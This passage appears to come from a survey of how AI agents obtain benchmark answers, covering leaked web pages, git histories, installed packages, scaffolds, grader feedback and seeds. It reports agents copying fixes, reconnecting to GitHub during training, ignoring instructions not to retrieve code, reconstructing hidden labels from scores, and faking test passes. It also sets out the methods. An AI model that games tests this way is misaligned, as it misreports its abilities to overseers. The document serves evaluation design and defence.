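Test runs can add material to the web. Some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page for each search a visitor makes, with the query in the page's address. Agents working on the same question tend to make similar queries. After enough runs, later agents can find pages that show how earlier agents broke the question down and what they suspected. One agent in the BrowseComp runs correctly concluded that other agents had already searched for the same puzzle.

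Such pages don't usually contain the answer, but an agent might still get a promising guess from them or become more confident that it is taking a test. Their effect on scores is unclear, but every evaluation on the open web adds more of them, and the evaluator can't delete pages from other people's sites.

Published evaluation logs are a more direct source of answers. Pang and colleagues found agents reading logs of earlier evaluations, including another system's final answer and a mark showing it was correct. Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open agents release complete trajectories so that others can look for contamination, and they released their own logs. But they also warn that logs can spread benchmark data, and they blacked out the answer in the example they printed. The appendix to *Glasseek* prints the answers to several benchmark questions in full, so search agents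 should not see that paper either.

### What blocklists stop and what they remove

The usual defence is a blocklist, a set of sites, addresses or words that the search tool refuses to return. Pang and colleagues block known dataset pages and code repositories, along with any address that contains a benchmark's name, and they filter both the queries and the results for similar keywords. They also stop agents from reading local answer files. They then compared five open search agents with and without these safeguards:

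| Model | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, unprotected | Accuracy on those runs, protected | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |

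Apodex-mini had a higher leakage rate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less because it could answer most of the affected questions anyway. Agents-A1 lost the most on both counts. Its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, below the 61.6% of Glasseeker-9B. Pang and colleagues were introducing Glasseeker-9B, so they had an interest in the result, and they list no leakage rate for it. Still, the losses closely match the arithmetic above. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of runs times a drop of 45.1 points is 5.1 points.

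Part of each loss may still come from honest evidence that the safeguards blocked along with the answers.

Anthropic published the blocklist it used for HLE. The list bars all of Hugging Face, several study-help sites and all of Qiita, a Japanese site where programmers share articles, along with individual items such as research papers, a post on X and a discussion thread. The broad entries remove a lot of legitimate material, since Hugging Face carries technical documentation and study sites explain chemistry. Because the matching is literal, the entry for Hugging Face's short domain also blocks any .com site whose name ends in "hf". A keyword filter for GAIA, another benchmark for agents, could similarly remove pages about Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping telescope.

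The narrow entries have the opposite problem. A list can bar a particular discussion thread only after someone has found the leak there. A mirror at a new address matches nothing on the list, and if it omits the benchmark's name, it also gets past the keyword filter. This is probably why blocking Hugging Face lowered the Perplexity agents' scores only a little. In addition to using its list, Anthropic had another model read every HLE transcript, then checked the flagged ones by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong. An improved version of this check later found three cases that the first had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

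Blocklists take little effort and stop the most obvious copies, so evaluators should use them, preferably with entries that block no more than the known leaks require. A filter that compares each retrieved page with the test question and withholds close matches would catch mirrors at any address, but it would miss translations and paraphrases. Because each filter misses some copies, Han and colleagues recommend layering several. Filters don't affect what a model remembers, which can matter more than the leaks. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching.

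### Forecasting the past

A blocklist works only when the evaluator can name the pages to block. In one common kind of test, the pages to block include nearly everything written after a certain date.

Forecasts of future events can take months or years to check, so researchers often test forecasting with questions whose outcomes they already know. They choose a cutoff date, limit the agent to information from before it, and ask for the probability that an event will happen after it. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

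Researchers commonly enforce the cutoff with the search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They retrieved about 100 pages through Google's filter for each of 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and had a language model grade every page for information from after the cutoff. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. An agent that reads ten pages instead of a hundred would meet fewer leaks, but these figures are far too high for the filter to count as a safeguard.

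They found that later information gets past the filter in several ways:

- The publisher updates an old page. A missile-tracking database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff, although it listed launches up to 2023.
- New material appears around an old article. A 2016 article was harmless, but its list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.
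- The page gives a false date. One page claimed a last update in 2020 and mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- The page omits something. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war told the forecaster that there had been none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect forecasts by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 with leak-free pages, almost the same as with no pages. With only pages that gave strong hints or the answer, it was 0.108. This gap probably overstates the effect in an ordinary test, where the few revealing pages would be mixed with dozens of others. The same model both rated the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, so any misreading could affect both steps.

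Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, had a cleaner comparison, because they had saved what four search services returned while their 150 questions were still open. After the events they ran the same queries again with date filters on. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results all but stated the outcome. They explain the failure in terms of what each search covers. Write S(Q, W) for the results of queries Q on the web W, with t for the cutoff and T for the later day of the test. The forecaster should see

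S(Q, W at time t),

but the filter supplies

the pages in S(Q, W at time T) whose stated date is t or earlier.

A filter on publication date lets through a match preview that the publisher later rewrote as a match report, because the page keeps its early date. It also removes undated pages, even if they were available before the cutoff.

The formula also shows a subtler leak. Even if every page were unchanged and correctly dated, the search engine would still choose and rank pages as it does on day T. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results was an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little connection to that date apart from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured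 the city's Institute of Virology. A forecaster could infer from such results that something was about to happen there. The researchers can't see inside the search engine, so they present these examples as strong hints rather than proof, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

The choice of questions can also leak an outcome, even without a search. Queen Elizabeth would have turned 100 in 2026. If a tester in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether she would live to 100, because its answer is already known, a forecaster that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is no.

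Developers of forecasting agents have responded by adding filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses four: the search engine's date limit, a language model that checks the text for information from after the cutoff date, date limits on the other tools, and a block on sites that announce the outcomes. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two, and its checking model is given each search result and the cutoff date but not the question. Later information remained in 1.37% of the results that passed these filters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a similar estimate, about 1.65% of all search results. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 33% of pages. The other two figures are much lower at least partly because they cover short excerpts from search results instead of whole web pages.

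The 1.37% leak rate applies to each search result, so the chance of a leak is higher for a whole question. An agent in the OracleProto tests could make four searches with five results each. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one among 20 results would be 1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰, or about 24%. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure, and many of them reveal little. Even so, evaluations that report a rate per result should also report a rate per question.

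Filtering out leaks can also bias the test. Paleka and colleagues note that an article updated after the event may originally have suggested the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read it and perhaps been misled. If the filter discards the updated article, the agent under test never sees that evidence and looks better than it should.

Filtering pages can't correct the ranking, because individual pages may not reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or ranking models from before the cutoff, but acknowledge that either may find much worse evidence. ForecastGym avoids the problem by replaying search results it saved while the questions were open.

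## Answers left in version histories, packages and files

Evaluators control what goes into the sandbox, though not what other people post about their tests. When a task is built from a past bug, the sandbox often contains the solution.

### Why the fix survives a rollback

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains why returning a copied project to an earlier date deletes nothing. Git, the program that keeps these version histories, uses named pointers to mark some commits, such as the newest one on the main branch. Returning to an earlier date only moves one of these pointers. Others, such as the tags on later releases, may still lead to the newer commits. Even commits with no pointer stay in the project's database until a clean-up removes them, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones.

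The image can also keep copies of the repaired code outside the version history. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn real security fixes into practice tasks for coding agents. They point out that image builders usually start from the repaired project, because they need its installation and build steps to succeed, and roll back the source files only afterwards. By then the installer has put a copy of the repaired code among the system's packages, and the build may have left other copies, which the rollback doesn't change.

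Some copies of an answer are almost impossible to avoid. The standard installer for Python packages, pip, contains its own copy of the requests library, so any sandbox with pip may also contain the answer to a task about requests. The only remedy Wang, Zhao and colleagues found was to delete pip, which is acceptable if the tests don't use it.

### The SWE-bench leak and its return

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's public issue page that agents could see commits from after the bug they were supposed to fix. One agent, working on the testing program pytest, found that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

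The benchmark's maintainers called this an ordinary bug. They had written code to remove the later history, believed it worked, and issued new images when they learned that it didn't. They had no automatic way to check old trajectories, so they relied on a quick search, which led them to think the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs. They also thought nobody had noticed it earlier because only recent models had started to look.

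IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history. The corrected score was 76.2%. The drop is much smaller than a quarter, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without copying.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports another gap in the code for removing later commits. The code cleaned only the histories of Python projects, so SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in other programming languages, still had its later commits, including the reference fixes. The code had removed the link to each project's public repository, but that doesn't delete commits already on disk. Some task descriptions also mentioned the number of the pull request (the developers' proposal to merge the fix),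 which an agent could use to find the right commit.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* removed the later commits and retested eight models with the same scaffold. No score rose. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Chance alone would probably have raised a few of the eight scores, so the leak seems to have helped at least some of the models.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that the leak raised affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. The study also compared 66 published scores with its own measurements. Only five published scores were above the range it measured, and four of those were on SWE-Bench Pro. The leaked history may help explain this.

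Removing the later commits from the image does not help if details in the task let the agent find them elsewhere. Shao and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task from OpenLibrary, a public book catalogue. The task's identifier contained the unique code of the public commit the task was based on. The agent downloaded the project, searched its history for the fix and copied the finished files.

### How models learn to look

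The maintainers' remark about recent models fits what two companies saw during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewarded behavior becomes more likely. If the reward depends on hidden tests, a copied fix gets the same reward as an original one.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on images that still contained later commits. The developers counted commands associated with searching the history and found that the model tended to earn its rewards by looking at the later commits. The count is a rough measure because engineers use some of the same commands for ordinary work.

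Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that got around the removal of the link to the public repository and of the branches and tags that point to later commits. Later in training, it reconnected its local copy to GitHub or downloaded the project again. The developers left network access on because agents need it to install software and read documentation. They blocked any tool call that contained both a link to the repository and a word associated with network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. They then read trajectories by hand and concluded that the copying had effectively stopped.

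A rule like this catches only the requests its designers anticipated. For example, it would miss an ordinary request to install the project's newest release, because that request need not mention the repository. With the blocker in place, the model learned to work for longer, and its average run grew from 50 to 130 turns.

Gui gave eight models 20 tasks from three large projects (the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM), with three attempts per task. The sandbox had no network connection and no later commits, so there was no answer to find. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model still took steps that Gui classifies as looking for the answer. Some models searched the history, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. These searches were concentrated on the harder tasks and often began after the model had stalled while working honestly.

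One DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old commit, so the fix might still be there. It looked in several places, found nothing and fell back on its own plan. Claude Opus 4.8, a ninth model used as a baseline, did something on Gui's list in only one task. That task was a build failure, where checking the installed packages is a normal part of the job.

Gui concludes that searching for the fix is a shortcut that models learned in leaky training environments. This is plausible, but his experiment can't show it, because he tested finished models and didn't vary their training. The Qwen and MiMo reports are better evidence, since those models' developers saw the behavior during training. Gui's counts may also include some innocent actions, since an engineer working on the Linux kernel has good reasons to list the source files installed on a machine.

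Looking for an answer is also different from finding one. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, an NVIDIA study, counted attempts, successful attempts, and runs in which a successful attempt was followed by a correct solution. They tested three models on SWE-bench Multilingual after cleaning the histories, and had a panel of three language models judge each trajectory. The results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were:

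| | Network open | Network closed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| Runs with a successful attempt | 79.2% | 34.0% |
| Runs with a successful attempt and a solved task | 72.1% | 26.3% |
| All runs that solved the task | 89.6% | 76.9% |

Closing the network hardly changed how often the model tried, but more than halved how often it succeeded. The remaining successes probably came mostly from memory, because Ludwig and colleagues also count code that a model reconstructs from its training data as a success. The judges agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of decisions about attempts and 82.3% of decisions about successes.

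### The AuraForge audit

Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied how often agents obtain an answer when they can. They used SusVibes, which has 186 Python tasks. Each task removes a feature from a real project and requires the agent to write it again, and the grader checks that the new version works and is secure. The researchers left the version history in place and the network open, but told the agents not to retrieve the original code.

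They count a run as retrieval if the agent sees the reference implementation, or something derived directly from it, by any route. Reading the current files or the functional tests doesn't count, nor does installing the packages that the project lists as requirements. Looking at a list of commit titles doesn't count either, on the grounds that a title reveals nothing until the agent opens the commit. This exemption is a little generous, since a good commit title may summarise the fix.

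The audit covered 5,174 runs by 26 combinations of agent and model. A simple search program flagged about a quarter of the runs as suspicious. A language model read the flagged runs and decided whether the agent had obtained the code, citing the steps where it did. By this count, agents retrieved the reference implementation in 16% of all runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. The language model did not read the unflagged runs, so the total excludes any retrievals in them.

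The agents got the code through four channels:

| Channel | Where the agent finds the code | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | A commit from before the feature was removed | Delete the history and supply the project as a single commit |
| Local copy | An installed package, build folder or bundled library | Remove the copies from the image |
| Internet | The project's files on a code-hosting site | Block the relevant commands while the agent works |
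| Package manager | A published release that contains the feature | Block the relevant commands while the agent works |

Most retrievals went through the version history, but in Jain's study at Cursor the most common source was the project's public website. The ranking probably depends on which channels each evaluator leaves open, so it is not a good guide to which one to close first.

The agents in this audit were explicitly told not to do this, but did it anyway in one in six runs. Instructions worked better in a study by Ludwig and colleagues, where telling agents to build their own solutions and naming the forbidden sources cut attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual from 59–91% of runs to 9–14%. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their figures are hard to compare, but in both a fair number of agents ignored the instructions.

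#### Past and future commits

Wang, Zhao and colleagues first hid only the commits that contained the reference code. Agents kept using the rest of the history, which still held earlier versions of the feature because developers usually build one over many commits. The researchers therefore deleted the whole history.

In bug-repair tasks, by contrast, the fix normally comes after the task's starting point, so earlier history is harmless. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, gives some useful checks for identifying leaks. A commit is a genuine leak if it cites the same issue number as the task, changes the same files as the reference fix and is dated after the starting point. But text that matches the fix doesn't always come from a leak. Developers often repair a bug by moving existing code or copying a pattern from a neighbouring file, so the agent may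 have found the same lines in the files it was given.

Regressions, which are bugs that return after someone has fixed them, fall between these cases. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task about bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The task description hinted that the bug was a regression. Before editing anything, the agent searched the full history for the relevant issue number and found the original fix. According to the paper, an older commit may already contain the fix for a regression. Removing only the later commits would therefore not be enough if the score is supposed to show that an agent can work out a repair from the code alone.

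#### Searching the image for copies

Deleting the version history doesn't remove the installed and compiled copies. To find them, Wang, Zhao and colleagues recreated the original version of each file they had removed a feature from, and compared it with every file in the image. This can find copies in places nobody thought to check. They removed copies that the project's own build had produced, but usually kept dependencies that contained the same code, because dependencies are part of the normal working environment.

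The researchers then ran the tests again, since removing a file can break a task. The security tests still had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. If the tests could not run without the leaked copy, the researchers left it in place and excluded the task.

### Answer files within reach

Sometimes the evaluator leaves the answers where the agent can read them. In the Ansible task in SWE-Bench Pro, for example, an agent found the repaired code in its container. Shao and colleagues report that the agent took the hidden tests from this leftover copy and ran them on its own work. It then compared every file it had changed with the developers' version and confirmed that they were identical. They suggest running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot read.

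AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, has several problems of this sort. In one task, the agent must train a very small neural network to judge positions in a board game. The agent's program ran in an image that also contained the test positions and their correct labels, so a program could have scored perfectly by reading the labels instead of learning to judge positions. Shao and colleagues found no evidence that the agent they examined did this.

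WebArena tests whether agents can carry out tasks on simulated websites. The agent works through a browser that could also open files on its own machine, including the task configuration, which contained the reference answers. The public code repository for NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, also contains 5,000 questions and their answers for one group of tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues note that isolating the grader can't fix this, because the answers are part of the published task set.

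### BenchJack's search for exploitable benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program called BenchJack to find such flaws before an evaluation starts. It directs a coding agent to first map how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then search the code for eight classes of flaw, and finally write an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

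They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found 219 flaws. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which collects varied tasks, the exploit worked for less than 90% of them.

Most of the successful exploits did not rely on leaked answers. Answers shipped with the test are one of the eight classes, and they were a main cause of the exploit on only two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench (a set of machine-learning competitions). On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack submitted a nine-line file that marked every test as passed, whatever the code did. This exploit does not reveal the correct repair, and deleting the version history would not prevent it.

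The researchers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. A single round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but running BenchJack again often turned up new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, remained highly exploitable. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the two benchmarks' basic design, which puts the agent's work and the grader in a shared environment that a patch to the code can't split.

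Repairs worked better on four benchmarks with sounder designs: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld (which tests the use of desktop software) and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the exploitable share of tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%. It reached zero for WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits in them. Claude Code, a coding tool, was used for both attack and defense, so it may have missed the same exploits in both roles.

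A benchmark can also be exploitable without ordinary agents having exploited it. BenchJack, which was told to cheat, could exploit nearly every task on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Shao and colleagues studied agents that were trying to complete their tasks. Among runs selected because they looked suspicious, they could show that a flaw affected the score in 14 of 130 on SWE-Bench Pro and 4 of 52 on Terminal-Bench.

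One AutoLab task asks for a fast program to match records from two tables. A file in the environment contained the correct number of matches, which an agent could have returned immediately. The agent being tested never opened the file and wrote a real program, so its score is sound. The task still needs fixing because another agent may use the answer in the file.

### Answers supplied by the scaffold

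Evaluators who clean the image can still overlook the scaffold, which is software that needs other packages to run. If the scaffold is installed in the sandbox and depends on the project being tested, it brings in a newer copy of that project. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found agents reading the original code in such a copy. When the researchers later collected training runs, they chose a scaffold called mini-swe-agent partly because it needs no packages inside the sandbox.

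A scaffold can also give the model answers directly. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, used an auditing tool called Meerkat to examine large collections of trajectories. They found leading entries on a public leaderboard whose scaffolds passed answers to the model. The model doesn't have to search in such a run, because the answer is included with its instructions. The trajectory may contain no suspicious tool call, and a reviewer who reads only one trajectory might mistake the answer for background notes. The pattern is easier to see when the same scaffold provides suspiciously apt notes for task after task.

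Cleaning the image and closing the network would not have prevented this, because on many leaderboards the competitors supply the scaffold. The organisers would have to inspect everything each scaffold sends to the model, or supply a scaffold themselves and run all the models in it.

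## Answers reconstructed from feedback and running code

Even if an evaluator removes every copy of the answers from the sandbox and the network, an agent may be able to work them out by querying something that depends on them, such as a grader that returns a score during the run.

### A hundred labels from a hundred scores

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the grader returns the exact share of correct answers for each submission. The agent first answers "yes" to everything and scores 0.57, so 57 of the hidden labels are "yes". It then changes its first answer to "no" and resubmits. If the score rises to 0.58, the first label is "no", and if it falls to 0.56, the label is "yes". The agent does the same with the next 98 questions, and the last label follows from the total. After 100 submissions, the agent has every label without needing to read the questions, although the evaluator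 meant to release only scores.

This method is slow compared with the limit set by how much information each reply can carry. A reply has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100 correct, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, where one bit can settle one yes-or-no question. Identifying the labels takes 100 bits if every combination is possible. Fifteen replies carry at most 99.87 bits, so any method that always succeeds needs at least 16.

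The true minimum is probably higher, because a reply carries the full 6.66 bits only if all 101 scores are equally likely. With random labels, a first submission usually gets close to 50 right, and its reply carries about 4.4 bits on average. An agent can still easily use fewer than 100 submissions, for example by changing two answers at a time. If both changes are right or both are wrong, the score moves by two and one reply reveals two labels. Otherwise the score stays the same, and one more submission shows which change was right. With random labels, this method takes about 75 submissions on average.

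A reply of "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit, so recovering all 100 labels takes at least 100 replies. How much each reply reveals in practice depends on the pass mark. If a pass requires 100 correct answers, each failure rules out only one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so guessing is hopeless. But if the pass mark is 60 and the agent has found a submission with exactly 60 correct answers, it can change one answer at a time. The submission fails if the original answer was right and still passes if it was wrong. Each submission therefore reveals one label, just as it would with exact scores, because the single-change method only uses whether the score rose or fell.

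### Hidden targets rebuilt in EdgeBench

Numerical labels can leak even faster. If the hidden value is y and the grader reports the absolute error |g − y| for a guess g, then y is either g plus the error or g minus it, and a second guess shows which. If the grader lists the error for every case, an agent can recover all the labels with two submissions.

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that exploited such errors. The benchmark, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, has 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours. It measures how well agents learn from experience, so they can submit work to a hidden grader repeatedly and use its feedback. In a task to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, an agent treated the error reported for each case as an equation and solved for the hidden targets. This took more than 400 submissions, presumably because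 each error combined several hidden numbers. The agent then submitted a table of the answers it had recovered, without using any physics.

The benchmark's developers found this while building and stress-testing the tasks, along with three other cases for which they give paired scores:

| Task | What the agent did | Score obtained | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow behind a cylinder | Rebuilt the hidden targets from reported errors | 1.000 | 0.165 (best submission that modelled the physics) |
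| Two-legged walking robot | Tuned its program to the one random seed the grader reused | 301.5 | about 12 (average of 100 local attempts) |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Made its results more variable and submitted 311 times | 1,501 (its best) | 484 (its mean) |
| Autolifter, a program-writing task | Got around a check against cheating | 0.980 | 0.121 (best submission by the intended method) |

Only the first agent recovered labels. The second learned something narrower, how to walk in the one simulated world that the grader always used. The NetHack agent may have learned nothing from most of its replies. EdgeBench's learning curves track the best score so far, and the best of 311 attempts at a game of chance will be far above the average even without learning. The Autolifter case is grader gaming, but it affected the score just as much.

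Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks, so these figures don't describe the published results. They also don't show how common the problem is, though it seems to be rare in ordinary runs. Shao and colleagues classified 352 runs with misleading scores by cause, and attributed 303 to publicly available answers and none to feedback. However, they rank inference from feedback among the harder leaks to detect, so their audit may have missed some cases.

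### The Ladder mechanism

Machine-learning competitions had this problem long before agent evaluations did. On sites such as Kaggle, competitors submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission matches a set of hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a competitor can climb such a leaderboard without knowing any individual label for certain.

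The competitor submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their slight advantages over chance. With n hidden labels, the error of the combined answers falls below one half by an amount that grows as √(k/n), so four times as many submissions produce about twice the false improvement. The combined answers are still no better than chance on labels outside the leaderboard set.

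Their remedy is to report a score only when it is clearly better than the last one reported. The organiser chooses a step size η and, for each competitor, remembers R, the lowest error reported so far. When a submission with error e arrives, the Ladder applies this rule:

- If e < R − η, report e, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and store the result as the new R.
- Otherwise, report R again.

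With a step of 0.05 and a current best error of 0.30, submissions with errors of 0.27 and 0.90 both get the reply 0.30. A submission with an error of 0.23 gets the reply 0.25. In the example with 100 labels, changing one answer moves the error by only 0.01, which is too little to trigger a new reply, so the single-change method would stall.

The Ladder works because the reported error can improve only about 1/η times, however often the competitor submits. Anyone could reconstruct the full list of replies from a short note of when the improvements came and how large they were. Blum and Hardt calculate that for k submissions this note needs at most

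(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits.

With a step of 0.05, that is about 358 bits for a thousand submissions and 578 bits for a million. A test with 10,000 yes-or-no labels holds 10,000 bits, so even a million submissions would reveal less than 6% of them. If the grader reported exact scores, 10,000 submissions would be enough to recover every label.

This bound implies that, with a suitable step size, the best error the leaderboard reports is very likely to stay close to the true error of the competitor's best submission, meaning its error on unlimited fresh examples of the same kind. The difference is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so a competitor gains little by submitting many times.

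Honest competitors seem to lose little as well. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition with a version that sets its own step size, and the ranking hardly changed. However, that version's test for a real improvement is mostly a rule of thumb, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

#### Limits with agents

The guarantee is weak for small tests. Without its constants and logarithm, the error bound is n^(−1/3), which is about 0.05 for 10,000 labels, 0.13 for 500 and 0.22 for 100. Agent benchmarks often have a few hundred tasks, and a reported error that may be off by 13 percentage points or more is too imprecise to distinguish two good models.

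A competitor who is already sure of some answers can also get more out of the Ladder by holding them back and adding them gradually, so that new submissions keep counting as improvements and keep earning replies (Hardt, 2017, *Climbing a shaky ladder*). In Hardt's simulations, a little random noise in the replies mostly neutralised the attack he was studying. A noisy version of the Ladder has a better guarantee of roughly n^(−0.4), or about 0.025 for 10,000 labels. Hardt also proves that no mechanism whose replies stay close to the measured score can beat n^(−1/3), so the better rate requires some noise.

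The simplest form of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each competitor and assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that when a competitor has M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes on the order of M/ε³ hidden examples. This matters for agents because it is easy to run many copies of one. Separate copies normally can't see the feedback the others receive, but a team of agents working on one task can pool it, and so can a developer who trains a model on the results of earlier runs. The evaluator would have to treat all these copies as a single competitor.

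The Ladder's replies may also be nearly useless to an agent debugging its work, because they don't distinguish a small improvement from a much worse result. This is tolerable in a competition to predict labels, but in a benchmark such as EdgeBench, which is meant to measure learning from feedback, it would remove much of the information the agent is supposed to learn from.

### Labels computed from a guessable generator

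Some evaluations compute their answers instead of storing them. A program generates each task from random numbers and computes the correct answer from the same numbers. The random numbers usually come from one starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone with both the program and the seed can therefore recompute the answers.

Shao and colleagues demonstrated this on MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. One task was a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. A good program balances trying options against using the best one found so far. The harness passed the random seed to the task as a visible setting. One agent wrote the seed into its program. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data almost exactly, then computed the hidden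 rewards from it and picked the best option every time. The score rose from about 0.4 for a genuine method to a perfect 1.0.

Searching 200,000 seeds resolves fewer than 18 bits of uncertainty, no matter how many hidden numbers the generator produces from the seed. The first round's data was precise enough to identify the correct seed. A secret, random 128-bit seed would have had about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

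The clue in the second task was more accidental. The agent had to work out from measurements of several variables which ones caused which. This is difficult because two variables that rise and fall together look much the same whichever is the cause. But the generator numbered the columns in causal order, with every cause before its effects. When the agent's program considered only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones, its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

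Neither solution opened a protected file. A reviewer who didn't know how the generator worked could mistake the first for a very good bandit program and the second for a reasonable modelling assumption. But these were test cases that Shao and colleagues constructed on tasks that otherwise looked clean. They found no misleading scores in 139 ordinary runs on a smaller version of MLS-Bench, and only 7 of their 352 misleading runs exploited a generator.

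Shao and colleagues also describe an ordinary run in which the agent's program used results from the grader's test to choose its strategy during that test. The task, from Terminal-Bench, was to write a program that fights other programs in the game CoreWars. The grader played 100 rounds against each opponent and let the program keep some data between rounds. The agent's program tried two strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won more often and used that one for the rest. They consider the score misleading because the task was to design one robust fighter, and this one relied on the test's fixed format. That is debatable, since the game includes this memory so that programs can adapt between rounds. If the benchmark's developers didn't want adaptation, they should have cleared the memory.

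### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time-horizon estimate

A grader has to run software to test it, and code that runs near the hidden tests may be able to send back information about them besides the score. METR observed this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal information about the hidden test suite. Rounding the score would not have prevented this, but grading in a separate container might have, depending on what the code could still send back.

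METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. This made the model's time horizon very hard to estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this measure, which describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

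p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's three ways of treating the cheating runs gave these estimates:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
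|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the same curve can give such different answers. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of runs on two-hour tasks and 20% of runs on 32-hour tasks. The curve through these points crosses 50% at 8 hours. Now suppose the model cheated in another 40% of the runs on the 32-hour tasks. If the evaluator counts those runs as successes, the success rate on these tasks rises to 60%, and the curve stays above 50% across the range of task lengths tested. Extended beyond that range, it crosses 50% at about 100 hours, more than twelve times the original estimate.

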